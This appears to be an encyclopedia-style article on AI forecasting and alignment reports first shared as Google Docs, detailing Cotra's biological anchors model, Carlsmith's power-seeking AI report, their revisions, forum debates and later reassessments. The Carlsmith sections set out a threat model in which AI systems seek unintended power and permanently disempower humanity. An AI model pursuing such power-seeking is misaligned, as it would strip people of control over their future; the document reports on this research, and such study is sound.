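# AI alignment and forecasting reports first released as shared Google Docs

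## What it means to release a report as a shared Google Doc

Between 2020 and 2023, several influential reports on advanced AI first reached the public as Google Docs. Some dealt with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. Others dealt with AI forecasting, which estimates when AI will reach a given level of ability and how quickly it will move past it. The authors wrote in Google's online word processor, let anyone with the link open the file, and announced it in a short post on an internet forum.

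Four of these reports illustrate the practice. Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) announced an attempt to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. It is usually called the biological anchors report because it uses quantities from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs, to guess how much computing power such an AI would need. Joe Carlsmith's *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021) assessed a six-premise argument that AI systems pursuing power could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Later that year, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released a report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of translating between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) estimated how long AI would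 take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them.

Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson wrote their reports at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk among other causes and is now called Coefficient Giving. ARC is a nonprofit research organisation that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano founded in 2021.

### Who can open the file, and what they can do there

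A Google Doc is stored on Google's servers, in Google Drive, and belongs to one account, the owner's. To release it, the owner clicks "Share", changes the general access from "Restricted" to "Anyone with the link", chooses what visitors may do, and copies the link. People can then open the file without signing in to an account, according to Google's help page on sharing. Visitors who are not signed in appear to others as anonymous animals, but the owner's name and email address are visible to everyone who has the link. A wider setting, "Public", also lets people find the file through a web search, though this difference matters less once somebody has posted the link on a public forum. Below, "shared document" means a Google Doc, or a Drive folder of them, that anyone with the link can open.

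Google offers three roles for visitors:

- A **viewer** can read the text and, unless the owner has switched this off, download, print or copy it.
- A **commenter** can also attach remarks and propose changes.
- An **editor** can rewrite the text and, by default, change who else has access.

An author releasing a report to the public would not let every reader edit it, so in practice the author chooses between view access and comment access. That choice also determines how much of the discussion the public can see.

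Folders work in much the same way, but an author can also add files to a shared folder without sending out a new link, because every file inherits the access that the owner gave to the folder. The folder of public reviews of Cotra's report grew this way. In September 2022, the forum post *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* announced that the folder now held a review by David Roodman, written in April 2020, before the report was public.

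Google did not design shared Docs for a mass readership. When more than 100 tabs or devices have a file open, only the owner and some editors can edit it. If a document crashes or updates slowly because too many people have it open, Google suggests collecting feedback through a separate form instead of comments. It also offers a "publish" function, which puts a copy on the web for people who only need to read it.

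### One address, a changing text

A link to a Google Doc opens the latest version, so an author can correct a report in seconds and everyone who opens the link afterward will see the correction. The edit also replaces the text that earlier readers saw, and Google does not require the author to mark the change or update the date at the top.

The header of Carlsmith's document still reads "Draft: April 2021", but the text has changed since then. The introduction now includes an author's note of May 2022, in which Carlsmith raises the estimated probability of catastrophe from about 5% to more than 10%, and the line below the header links to an arXiv version first posted in June 2022. Carlsmith flagged and dated the important revision, but smaller ones are harder to spot. On 1 May, in the discussion under his forum post, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), he referred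 a reader to footnote 178. By 7 May he was calling it "footnote 179, previously 178". A new footnote had evidently been added before it within ten days of the release, so anyone who had cited the old number was now pointing to the wrong note.

Google records such changes in the document's version history, which lists past versions and shows who changed the document and when. An editor can open, copy or restore an earlier version. According to Google's *Find what's changed in a file*, people without permission to edit a file cannot see its version history, so it is hidden from the public, who can only view or comment.

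A Google Doc's version history is an imperfect archive, even for the author. Google sometimes merges revisions, though an editor can prevent this by naming versions, up to 40 per document. The owner can also permanently delete unnamed versions. A reader who wants the text as it stood on a particular day needs a copy that somebody downloaded or a web archive captured at the time.

### Comments and suggested edits

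An inline comment is a remark that a reader attaches to a highlighted passage. It appears beside the passage, and other people with comment or edit access can reply. This is a convenient way to take criticism of a long technical report, because readers can object to a parameter where it appears, without quoting the paragraph first.

These discussions may not stay intact. According to Google's *Use comments, action items, & emoji reactions*, people can edit or delete comments, or "resolve" a thread, which closes it but leaves it available in the comments panel. Each document also has a maximum number of comments. When a file reaches it, Google advises making a copy without the resolved threads and continuing there, which leaves those threads only in the original, at a different address.

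Besides commenting, a reader can suggest an edit by typing the change directly into the text, where it appears in a new colour, with any deleted words crossed out. Google emails the owner about the suggestion, and the original wording stays until someone with edit access accepts the change.

Google (2014) introduced suggested edits in June 2014 for anyone with comment access. It also announced that people with view access would not see suggestions until an editor accepted them, and would no longer see ordinary comments. So when an author gives the public only view access, ordinary readers see clean text even if reviewers are arguing in the comments on every page.

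### Pointing to a passage

Page numbers are an unreliable way to cite a document that can still grow, because any addition pushes later text along, as happened with Carlsmith's footnotes. Google Docs also has a "pageless" format, which leaves no page numbers to cite.

If the author formats section titles with the built-in heading styles, Google Docs can generate a table of contents with a link to each section, as Google's *Add a title, heading, or table of contents in a document* describes. Each heading also has its own web address, which is the document's address with a code added at the end, so a person citing the report can link directly to that section. To make a more exact point in the text linkable, an editor can insert a bookmark there.

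A heading link keeps working when the author adds text above the heading, but it is only as precise as the author's headings. Carlsmith's go down to sections numbered like 4.3.1.2, most of them a page or two long. Heading links were also somewhat obscure when these reports came out. According to a notice to staff at Berkeley Lab, an American national laboratory that uses Google's software, the menu option for copying a heading's link arrived in August 2023, after all four releases. Until then, a reader had to know to click on a heading in the table of contents or the outline and copy the link from there.

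### The release post

Nobody will come across an unlisted link by chance, so each report needed an announcement, here called a release post. These posts appeared on three connected websites. LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning and AI. Posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a smaller site for alignment researchers, also appear on LessWrong. The EA Forum belongs to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

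A release post is usually short. It names the question, links to the document, and explains how seriously to take the contents. In a four-paragraph post on LessWrong on 18 September 2020, Cotra linked to a Google Drive folder, warned that the numerical estimates were "very much in flux", and asked readers not to spread key graphics on Facebook or Twitter, since the conclusions were not yet the foundation's institutional view. Carlsmith's post was two paragraphs long. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson (2023) presented another draft and told readers that the post would not summarise it. All three used the word "draft", but ARC wrote that it had "published" its report. It also offered to answer even basic or confused questions under the post throughout December.

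Comments under a release post differ from comments inside the document in that anyone can read them, and each has a name and a date. The disagreement over Carlsmith's 5% estimate is still there in full. Rob Bensinger objected on 30 April 2021 that the figure implied far too much confidence that things would go well, and Carlsmith defended the method at length the next day. But forum comments aren't attached to specific passages, so commenters have to quote the text or cite a footnote number that may change.

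Discussion of a report can also be spread across several posts. In December 2020 a forum user named Aaron copied Ajeya Cotra's post to the EA Forum, with her permission and a warning that she might not check the comments there. The copy has no comments. The LessWrong original, *Draft report on AI timelines*, has comments and a very long list of later posts that link to it, the latest from July 2026. Many of those are reviews, replies or updates, so a newcomer who reads only the comments under the original post will miss much of the argument.

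### How a preprint or a web page differs

Researchers in computer science more often release new work as a preprint, a paper made public before peer review or without it. Most of them use arXiv, a free server that gives each paper a permanent identifier, a date stamp and a version number. If the author changes the text, the new text becomes version 2 and version 1 stays available. An author cannot remove a version once it is public, according to the arXiv help page *Submission Version Availability*. Withdrawing a paper adds a new version that contains a reason but no text, and readers can still open the earlier ones.

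arXiv explains its reasons for this in another help page, *To replace an article*. If authors could alter a paper without creating a new version, their changes would in effect be backdated, which arXiv considers open to abuse. Authors can correct a paper on the day they submit it, before it is announced, but after that arXiv asks them to replace papers no more than once a week. It also encourages them to say what they changed, warning that readers otherwise "generally assume the worst".

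Every arXiv paper also receives a DOI, a permanent identifier that the publisher can redirect if the paper's web address changes. All versions of a paper share this DOI, which always leads to the newest one, so anyone citing the exact wording they read has to give the version number too. Here, "fixed version" means a dated copy whose text cannot change without a new version number, such as an arXiv paper or a PDF in an archive.

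A report on an organisation's own website falls between the two. It has a stable-looking address and a date, and readers may take it as more official than a document marked "draft", but the organisation can edit the page at any time. The web version of Davidson's report is dated 27 June 2023. An editor's note above the text says that the article was published under the foundation's former name and that some of its content may be outdated. Somebody must have added that note after the renaming without changing the date. The page is also only "Part 0" of the report, with links to the remaining parts and a folder of further material. It is not a fixed version by the definition above.

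Of the four reports, only Carlsmith's later received a fixed version from its author.

| Report | Author | Release date | Shared document | Later fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Cotra | 18 September 2020 | Google Drive folder | None; still a draft |
| Power-seeking AI | Carlsmith | 28 April 2021 | One Google Doc | arXiv paper, June 2022 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | ARC | December 2021 | One Google Doc | None |
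| Takeoff speeds | Davidson | 23 January 2023 | Several Google Docs and a folder | None; Part 0 is also a web page |

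## The biological anchors report of 2020, which stayed a draft

Ajeya Cotra began work on the biological anchors report in about May 2019, three months after OpenAI released the language model GPT-2, and finished most of it in July 2020, a month after GPT-3. Open Philanthropy then reviewed it internally, and on 18 September she posted it on LessWrong. In the release post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra explained that she had not fully incorporated the feedback she had received since July. She had concentrated on the model's structure, so many of its inputs were still rough, and she warned that there might be errors.

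In a notice at the top of the third part of *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) explained why Open Philanthropy had released the report unfinished. ("TAI" is short for transformative AI.) The foundation wanted to gather feedback more easily, inform people in the effective altruism community, and let others build on the work. Cotra also warned that the foundation might "edit it substantially" later. The project had grown out of discussions with two technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, but Cotra took sole responsibility for the conclusions.

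Cotra asked readers not to share the report "in a low-bandwidth way". One commenter asked whether this contradicted posting the link on a public forum. Another, Ben Pace, thought she meant one-line summaries in places like Twitter, where posts spread more easily if they leave out the nuance, and that she would welcome longer discussion. Cotra confirmed this. A third, Raemon, suspected that the format itself helped, because a "hard-to-navigate google doc" would not easily go viral or attract citations.

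### What was in the folder

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* consists of four Google Docs, each with its own page numbers, and papers that cite it give different total lengths. Part 1 introduces the framework and includes graphs of the results. Part 2 estimates how the computation needed to train an AI model grows with the model's size. Part 3 sets out the anchors and how much computation each implies. Part 4 converts these amounts into dates and responds to objections.

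Cotra also supplied a spreadsheet and a quantitative model written in Python. The model was in a Google Colab notebook, which lets people run code in a web browser. The organisation Ought had helped connect the notebook to Elicit, the forecasting platform it was then developing. Users could enter their own estimates of, for example, how much computation a transformative AI would run on, how many data points its training would need, and how likely each anchor was to be the right one. The notebook then drew their probability curve for the arrival of transformative AI next to those of Cotra, Tom Davidson and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. All three had attached notes explaining their choices.

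Critics could adjust the report's model as well as argue with its text. When a commenter suggested that a much larger version of GPT-3 might already be transformative, Cotra replied that the way to express this view was to put most of the weight on one particular anchor and perhaps narrow its range. One enthusiast on LessWrong thought everyone should derive their forecasts from variations on the model, and compared it to the models climate scientists use. Another commenter congratulated Cotra on the effort but did not change his mind at all, because he believed that brains and today's AI systems run on different kinds of algorithm and that comparing them quantitatively could reveal very little.

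### How the model produces a date

In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Filan's interview with her about the report, Cotra described transformative AI as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of about every 25. The report's model estimates when somebody could afford to train a single AI model that would have this effect once many copies were in use. Cotra used that date as a proxy for when transformative AI would arrive, but acknowledged that it might arrive sooner by another route, or later if something other than computing power was in short supply.

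For each future year, the model compares the amount of computation required with the amount that would be affordable. Both are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic steps of computer arithmetic.

The estimate of the computation required starts from the human brain. Drawing on an earlier report by Joe Carlsmith, Cotra assumed that a synapse, the connection between two neurons, fires about once a second and does the equivalent of one to ten FLOP each time. This gives a central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the whole brain. Some people object that such an impressive organ must be doing far more computation somewhere. Cotra answered that the brain has about a thousand times more synapses than neurons, so each neuron would have to do over a thousand times more computation internally than a synapse does for it to matter much. Carlsmith had looked for hidden computation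 and found most candidates implausible.

She then added a couple of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) because engineers' products tend to be less efficient than evolution's. Cameras, for example, are less efficient than eyes. She also subtracted about one order of magnitude because a transformative model would not need every ability that a human brain has. The resulting estimate for the model was 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times the figure for the brain.

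Cotra used scaling laws, which describe how much data AI models need as they grow, to get from the compute needed to run such a model to the compute needed to train it. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, explained the arithmetic in the comments under *Draft report on AI timelines*. The median model has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and needs about 10¹³ data points. If each data point took one second of the model's activity, training would take 10¹⁶ × 10¹³, or 10²⁹ FLOP. Cotra's own distributions centred on a figure ten times higher, probably because she combined whole distributions while Shah multiplied medians.

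But a data point may take much longer than a second. A model gets immediate feedback when it predicts the next word, but feedback on a plan for a scientific project might take months. Cotra called this delay the effective horizon length and was so unsure of it that she used three anchors, each assuming a different length. The other three anchors use different biological quantities.

| Anchor | Assumption | Weight |
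|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon neural network | Roughly brain-sized model; each data point takes 1 to 1,000 seconds | 20% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | The same, with 1,000 to 1 million seconds (about 12 days) | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | The same, with 1 million to 1 billion seconds (about 32 years) | 15% |
| Genome | The model has about as many parameters as the human genome holds information | 10% |
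| Lifetime | Training takes what a brain computes in 32 years, adjusted upward | 5% |
| Evolution | Training takes what all animal brains have computed over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | | 10% |

Each weight is Cotra's probability that the anchor describes the cheapest way to get a transformative model, and the final 10% covers the chance that none of them works. The three neural network anchors run from very roughly 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, and the evolution anchor is about 10⁴¹. The lifetime anchor is 10²⁴ FLOP before adjustment, which somebody might already have been able to pay for in 2020. Cotra gave it only 5% because AI had not yet had a large economic effect. She told Filan that the model's answer spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

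Three trends determine how quickly the requirement comes within reach:

- **Spending.** The most expensive training run in a published paper had cost about $1 million. Cotra expected a run costing $1 billion by 2025, after which spending would double about every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP.
- **Hardware.** The amount of computation a dollar buys would double every two and a half years.
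- **Algorithms.** Better methods would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.

Cotra estimated that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. With two doublings of that figure by 2025, a billion-dollar training run would have about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, tens of thousands of times too little even for the short-horizon anchor. Closing that gap would take decades on the model's trends, and its median estimate for the year is 2052.

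This is the year by which there is an even chance that somebody could afford the training run. Cotra guessed that the reasons to expect transformative AI itself later than this, such as a lack of suitable data, roughly cancelled the reasons to expect it earlier, and she rounded her median for its arrival to 2050. She considered 2040 the earliest plausible median and 2080 the latest.

### The discussion under the release post

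Shah's comment was a draft of his October 2020 newsletter. It contained every main step of the model, the weights and the 2052 median in bold type, but a note in angle brackets replaced the graphs. Shah had removed them because they were "in flux and easy to share in a low-bandwidth way". This complied with the wording of Cotra's request, although the median was about as easy to share as a graph. He also gave his own median forecast of about 2055, which he had made with her spreadsheet after dropping the genome anchor, shifting weight towards shorter horizons and lowering the spending forecast.

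Another early commenter, Daniel, wasn't sure whether the report was out. He had enough disagreements for a post of his own and offered to hold it until "after the report is out". Cotra told him there was "no need to wait for a more official release", which could take a long time because she was prioritizing other projects.

One of Daniel's disagreements with Cotra concerned her correction for the state of AI in 2020. She reasoned that if a training run about as large as the biggest so far were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have done it already, so she cut the smallest amounts of computation out of her distributions. Daniel thought this unfair unless she also marked down the largest amounts, since AI was doing much better than one would expect if it were still fifteen orders of magnitude short. Cotra replied that she had already done so by giving the long-horizon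 and evolution anchors lower weights, which she thought was what the evidence against very large requirements supported. The evidence against small requirements ruled out particular amounts of computation, so she cut those directly.

A comment by a user called abergal looks more important now than it probably did then. She was very uncertain about how fast algorithms would improve and thought the model should represent this with a broad range of possibilities. Cotra "definitely" agreed, and called it one of the most important directions for future research, along with effective horizon length and model size. Another commenter, Ofer, asked whether she had allowed for a feedback loop in which AI models help researchers train better AI models. Evolution has no equivalent, since animals don't use their intelligence to make natural selection more efficient.

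The genome anchor found little support in the comments. Shah ignored it in his own forecast, and a commenter called Steve argued that it compared the wrong things. He likened the genome to the handful of settings engineers choose before training, and what a person learns in a lifetime to the training itself. He guessed that finding good settings would take 10 to 100 training runs, each comparable to a human lifetime. Someone else estimated that this would change the forecast to a 50% chance of affordable transformative AI by about 2035.

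Some comments recorded changes to the report's files. Eleni, an intern at Open Philanthropy, wrote that she had added an anchor for a scaled-up language model and fixed "a couple of minor numerical inconsistencies" between the report and the quantitative model. She left the old model in place, gave the new files names beginning with "(GPT-N)", and noted that the sheet with Cotra's best guesses did not reflect the new anchor. A reader who found both sets of files in the folder would have needed her comment to understand them.

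### Other people's summaries

Cotra never published the more official release. In August 2022 she still called the report "my draft report", and a copy of Part 3 saved in October 2025 is dated July 2020 and marked "work in progress" at the top. There is no arXiv paper or archived PDF from her. In March 2026, the episode notes of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) linked the report's name to a Google Drive folder.

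Meanwhile, several people wrote shorter accounts that did have fixed dates and ordinary web addresses. Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, published a version for lay readers, *Forecasting transformative AI: the "biological anchors" method in a nutshell* (2021). He called the biological anchors forecast the one he found most informative, but considered its complexity a drawback because it was hard to explain and its many assumptions made it less reliable. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, produced *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), a guide with a clickable diagram linked to the relevant parts of the report. Cotra gave detailed feedback on the guide.

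The best-known summary is probably *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022), by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander explained the report as background to an attack on it by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding writer on AI risk. The editors of the *Best of LessWrong* book series printed the essay in their third volume, *The Carving of Reality*. According to a note on the LessWrong copy of the essay, it served as a "(shorter) replacement" for Cotra's draft, which makes it the nearest thing to a fixed edition of the report.

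Summaries can be wrong. In a later essay, Alexander gave the number of anchors as five and the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, where Shah had six and 10⁴¹. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky made a more serious complaint, that most of Yudkowsky's critique seemed to be aimed at assumptions the report explicitly did not make, and that people who read the critique could easily get the wrong impression of both the report and Open Philanthropy's opinion of it.

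Open Philanthropy had not adopted Cotra's conclusions, but Karnofsky described the method as the biggest input into his own thinking about timelines, apart from his trust in other people's judgement. Cotra told Filan that the main question for the foundation had been whether there was a good case for at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, a threshold from a 2016 blog post by Karnofsky. A good case would justify spending more on AI risk and making specific bets about which institutions and techniques would matter. The foundation had already been acting provisionally on the assumption that the chance was that high, and the draft supported it.

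### Cotra's update of 2022

On 2 August 2022 Cotra revised her forecast in a forum post, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, but did not issue a new version of the report. She recalled that in 2020 she had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15%, with a median of about 2050. She raised the chance by 2036 to 35% and moved the median to about 2040.

The biggest reason was that Cotra had lowered her bar for a transformative model. While writing the report, she had imagined that such a model would need to do almost everything a remote worker can do, scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of AI research might be enough. If AI made that research ten times faster, work towards an AI scientist that would take humans a decade would take about a year.

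This also changed her view of horizon lengths. She had expected that transformative AI would have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, and that training it to do so would take a lot of compute because each practice task would take a long time. An AI that mainly wrote code for AI research might not need this ability, so the short-horizon anchors, which required less compute, became more plausible. She also gave explicit weight to the possibility that scaling up language models would be enough, the case Eleni had added to the model files.

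Cotra also corrected her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which had been too low by a factor of nearly ten. She moved the starting point but kept the rate of improvement.

One piece of evidence pointed to a later date instead, and readers argued about it. Cotra had assumed that the data needed to train a model grows more slowly than the model itself, in proportion to its number of parameters raised to the power 0.8. In 2022 researchers published the Chinchilla result, which showed that for the best use of computing power, data should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters. A brain-sized model would then need more data than she had thought, and so would arrive later. One commenter under *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* asked how a better way of training AI could delay it when developers were free to go on using the old one. Another reader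 replied that the result makes it more expensive to train a model of a particular size, but cheaper to reach a particular level of performance. The first commenter accepted this logic but saw no reason why AI should need to be a particular size.

Cotra acknowledged that psychology might be influencing how much she changed her timelines. A large change would make people doubt how reasonable she had been in 2020, which tempted her to change them too little. On the other hand, most of her friends expected AI soon, and she heard constant criticism that her timelines were too long and very little that they were too short.

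Cotra's 2022 figures are her personal judgement, not the result of rerunning the model. In a comparison of published forecasts, Epoch AI listed the two separately, with a median of 2052 for the report's model and 2040 for Cotra.

### How the forecast has held up

Alexander returned to the subject on 12 February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thought most of the report's premises had held up very well. AI had improved largely because companies built enormous data centres, as Cotra had expected, and progress had been fairly smooth. But her timeline looked about twenty years too long.

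For the explanation, he drew on John Crox's review of Davidson's 2023 model, which extends Cotra's. The key quantity is effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. Using data from Epoch AI, Alexander reported that effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200.

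The 3.6 figure is a little suspect because Alexander gives the same number for the actual growth in raw computation, before any allowance for algorithms. Crox (2025), in *The Takeoff Speeds Model Predicts We May Be Entering Crunch Time*, had compared growth of about 12-fold a year with about 2.5-fold in Davidson's model. Cotra's trends for the years after 2025 also multiply to about 2.5, although she expected faster growth before then. The forecast was much too slow whether the correct figure is 3.6 or 2.5.

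Alexander traced most of the error to algorithms. He estimated that they had improved about threefold a year, while Cotra had assumed about 30%. She had warned in the report that "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and that she had spent less time on this than on any other main component. Her main source was a 2020 study of image-classifying programs by Hernandez and Brown. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers had been working directly on that benchmark and nobody could yet do the same for transformative AI.

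Her adjustment went in the wrong direction, but even without it her estimate of progress would have been too low. Halving every 16 months is an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year, far short of threefold. Alexander explained that later research found that measured progress depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. AlexNet's performance was impressive in 2012, but matching it had become easy, and progress was faster at the frontier of AI.

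He also suggested that correcting this one number would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations, and reported that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when Crox enters Epoch AI's figures. Crox's review supports a weaker claim. The new growth figures, which cover spending and hardware as well as algorithms, only moved the forecast date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. To reach about 2030, Crox also had to assume that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate a few per cent of AI research, which lowered the estimate of how much computation full automation would take. Crox called this second change "more debatable".

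Yudkowsky had expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander did not think this had happened, though he gave Yudkowsky credit for predicting that AI would arrive well before 2050. He was also impressed by a criticism from Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research, who had called the model overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for important trends such as algorithmic efficiency. In September 2020, abergal had made much the same point under the release post, and Cotra had accepted it.

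### What somebody who opens only the folder would miss

There is little sign that any of this led to changes in the four documents. Ordinary readers can't open the version history, but comparing quotations provides a rough check. A commenter under Cotra's 2022 update quoted two paragraphs on algorithmic progress from the report, and Alexander quoted the same two in 2026. The quotations are identical apart from footnote marks, so the passage with the report's most damaging mistake seems to have gone unrevised for years after people began to question it. The commenter was replying to one of those people, who had heard that algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year and had asked Cotra whether she still assumed a doubling time of two and a half years.

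A reader who opens only the folder gets the full reasoning and candid warnings about its weak points, but cannot tell which warnings turned out to matter. They also miss the change in Cotra's median and the tenfold correction to the price of computing. The notice at the top of Part 3 might mislead them slightly. It mentions possible substantial edits, so a reader in 2025 could reasonably have assumed that the text was up to date.

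The release post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, is a better place to start. Cotra's wording there has not changed either, but by August 2026 its list of later posts included her 2022 update, Crox's review and several critiques. The list covers only LessWrong and its sister forums. Alexander's retrospective appeared on his own blog, so the list leads to it only indirectly, through "Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors", posted three days later.

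## The power-seeking AI report of 2021, which moved to arXiv

Joe Carlsmith's *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* began, like Cotra's report, as a draft that anyone with the link could read. After releasing it on 28 April 2021, Carlsmith posted it on arXiv, replaced the arXiv version once, and cut the text to less than half its length for a book from Oxford University Press. He also published reviews in which other people gave their own probabilities for each step of his argument. His estimate of the risk roughly doubled during this time, so different versions give different figures.

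### Six premises and a 5% risk

In the report, Carlsmith asked how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 through gaining power that nobody intended it to have. He defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

The argument applies to what Carlsmith called APS systems, for "Advanced, Planning, Strategically aware". These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using models of the world, and those models are reasonably accurate about what power over people would do for the systems.

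He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true. The short names below come from the spreadsheet of reviewers' answers.

| Premise | What it claims | Probability | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | By 2070, people will be able to build APS systems and afford to | 65% | AI may progress more slowly |
| Incentives | There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | Specialised systems that don't plan may do most of the work |
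| Alignment difficulty | Safe ones will be much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | Testing may expose most problems before anyone uses the system |
| High-impact failures | Some will seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller accidents may prompt people to act first |
| Disempowerment | This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | A trillion dollars of damage is still far from total loss of control |
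| Catastrophe | That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems might create a good future anyway |

Multiplying the probabilities gives the headline estimate:

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

The product is 5.1% before rounding. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment lower it most, each cutting the running total by more than half. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all six premises. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

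Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. All this is in a footnote. Replying to an objection from Rob Bensinger, he wrote that he might give the range more prominence in the main text, but it is still in the footnote.

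Bensinger also distrusted the method. People are reluctant to call any single claim nearly certain, so the more premises an argument has, the lower the product of their probabilities tends to be. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. One reader on LessWrong illustrated it with ten additional premises that nobody would seriously dispute. If a forecaster is too modest to go above 99% on any of them, the ten together lower the estimate by about 10%.

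Carlsmith had anticipated the problem and restated the argument in an appendix with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to 4.6%, which he rounded to 5%. But this is weak support for the original figure, because he deliberately kept his probabilities consistent and admitted he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. He also pointed out that a forecast with few premises has the opposite fault, since it can hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

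### What changed on the way to arXiv

Carlsmith posted the report on arXiv on 16 June 2022, almost 14 months after the release. The argument and the six probabilities are the same as in the Google Doc. The paper adds an abstract and a list of references, where the Doc has only links. The access date given for the references is 29 April 2022. Carlsmith thanked Sara Fish for help with the formatting and bibliography.

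The footnote with the range is number 181 in both texts, but the page numbers differ. The section on probabilities starts on page 64 of the Doc and page 47 of the paper. The paper keeps "April 2021" from the Doc's header but drops the word "Draft", so either 2021 or 2022 is a defensible date. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses 2022.

The last paragraph of the main text also differs slightly. In the Doc, Carlsmith warns of a risk that humanity will end up "permanently and unintentionally disempowered". In the arXiv text the second adverb is "involuntarily", which he used again in the shorter version. He seems to have improved the sentence for arXiv without updating the Doc.

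Carlsmith posted version 2 of the paper to arXiv on 13 August 2024. Any reader can compare it with version 1, but comparing past versions of the Google Doc requires edit access.

### From 5% to more than 10%

In May 2022, shortly before the arXiv release, Carlsmith added dated notes raising his estimate to more than 10%, but left the original calculation unchanged. The section on probabilities therefore opens with the new figure, followed by several pages deriving the old one.

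The notes do not give new probabilities for the premises, so nobody can reconstruct the change from the report. Shorter timelines are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because even if Carlsmith had become certain that people would build APS systems by 2070, the product of the probabilities would have risen only to 7.9%. Raising both alignment difficulty and disempowerment from 40% to 57% would have been enough, but so would many other combinations.

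| Form | Where it records the change | Figure a reader would take away |
|---|---|---|
| Google Doc as released, April 2021 | Nowhere; it came a year later | About 5% |
| Google Doc since May 2022 | Introduction and start of the probabilities section | About 5%, now above 10% |
| arXiv paper | The same two places and the abstract | About 5%, now above 10% |
| Shorter version | Its conclusion has only the new figure | Above 10% |
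| Spreadsheet of reviews | Nowhere | 5% |

The abstract makes the biggest practical difference because it gives both figures, while someone who opens the Doc has to reach the end of the introduction's argument, on the third page, to find them. Even readers who know both figures may treat 5% as the result. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary on the EA Forum, reports a "roughly 5% chance" as the report's conclusion and mentions the increase in the next sentence. The summary describes the text accurately, but it starts with a number that the report's author no longer believed.

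### The shorter version

Carlsmith (2023), in *[Linkpost] Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, announced on 22 March 2023 that he had edited the report for a forthcoming collection of academic essays. He posted a PDF immediately, and an audio version read by a human narrator is also available. In the conclusion, he put the risk that he would live to see humanity disempowered at "greater than 10%" and did not mention 5%.

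The collection took another two and a half years. Oxford University Press published *Essays on Longtermism* on 2 September 2025, as a 608-page hardback and a free PDF. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) edited it and included both supporters and critics of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

The book gives Carlsmith's argument a publisher, editors and a DOI, and a newcomer may well prefer an essay to a report of about 70 pages. Anyone who wants to check his reasoning in full still needs the report. A citation to the essay also points to a different text from the one reviewers criticised in 2021.

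### Publishing the reviews

On 16 December 2021, Carlsmith released ten reviews that Open Philanthropy had solicited (*Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*). Eight had named authors, and the other two were anonymous, one by a software engineer on an AI research team and one by an academic computer scientist. An economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public.

All but one of the reviews are separate Google Docs, with Carlsmith's replies in blue. The exception is *Comments on Carlsmith's 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'* (2021), a LessWrong post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk. A public spreadsheet has one row per reviewer, with a summary of their main objections, their probability for each premise, their overall estimate and a link to the full review.

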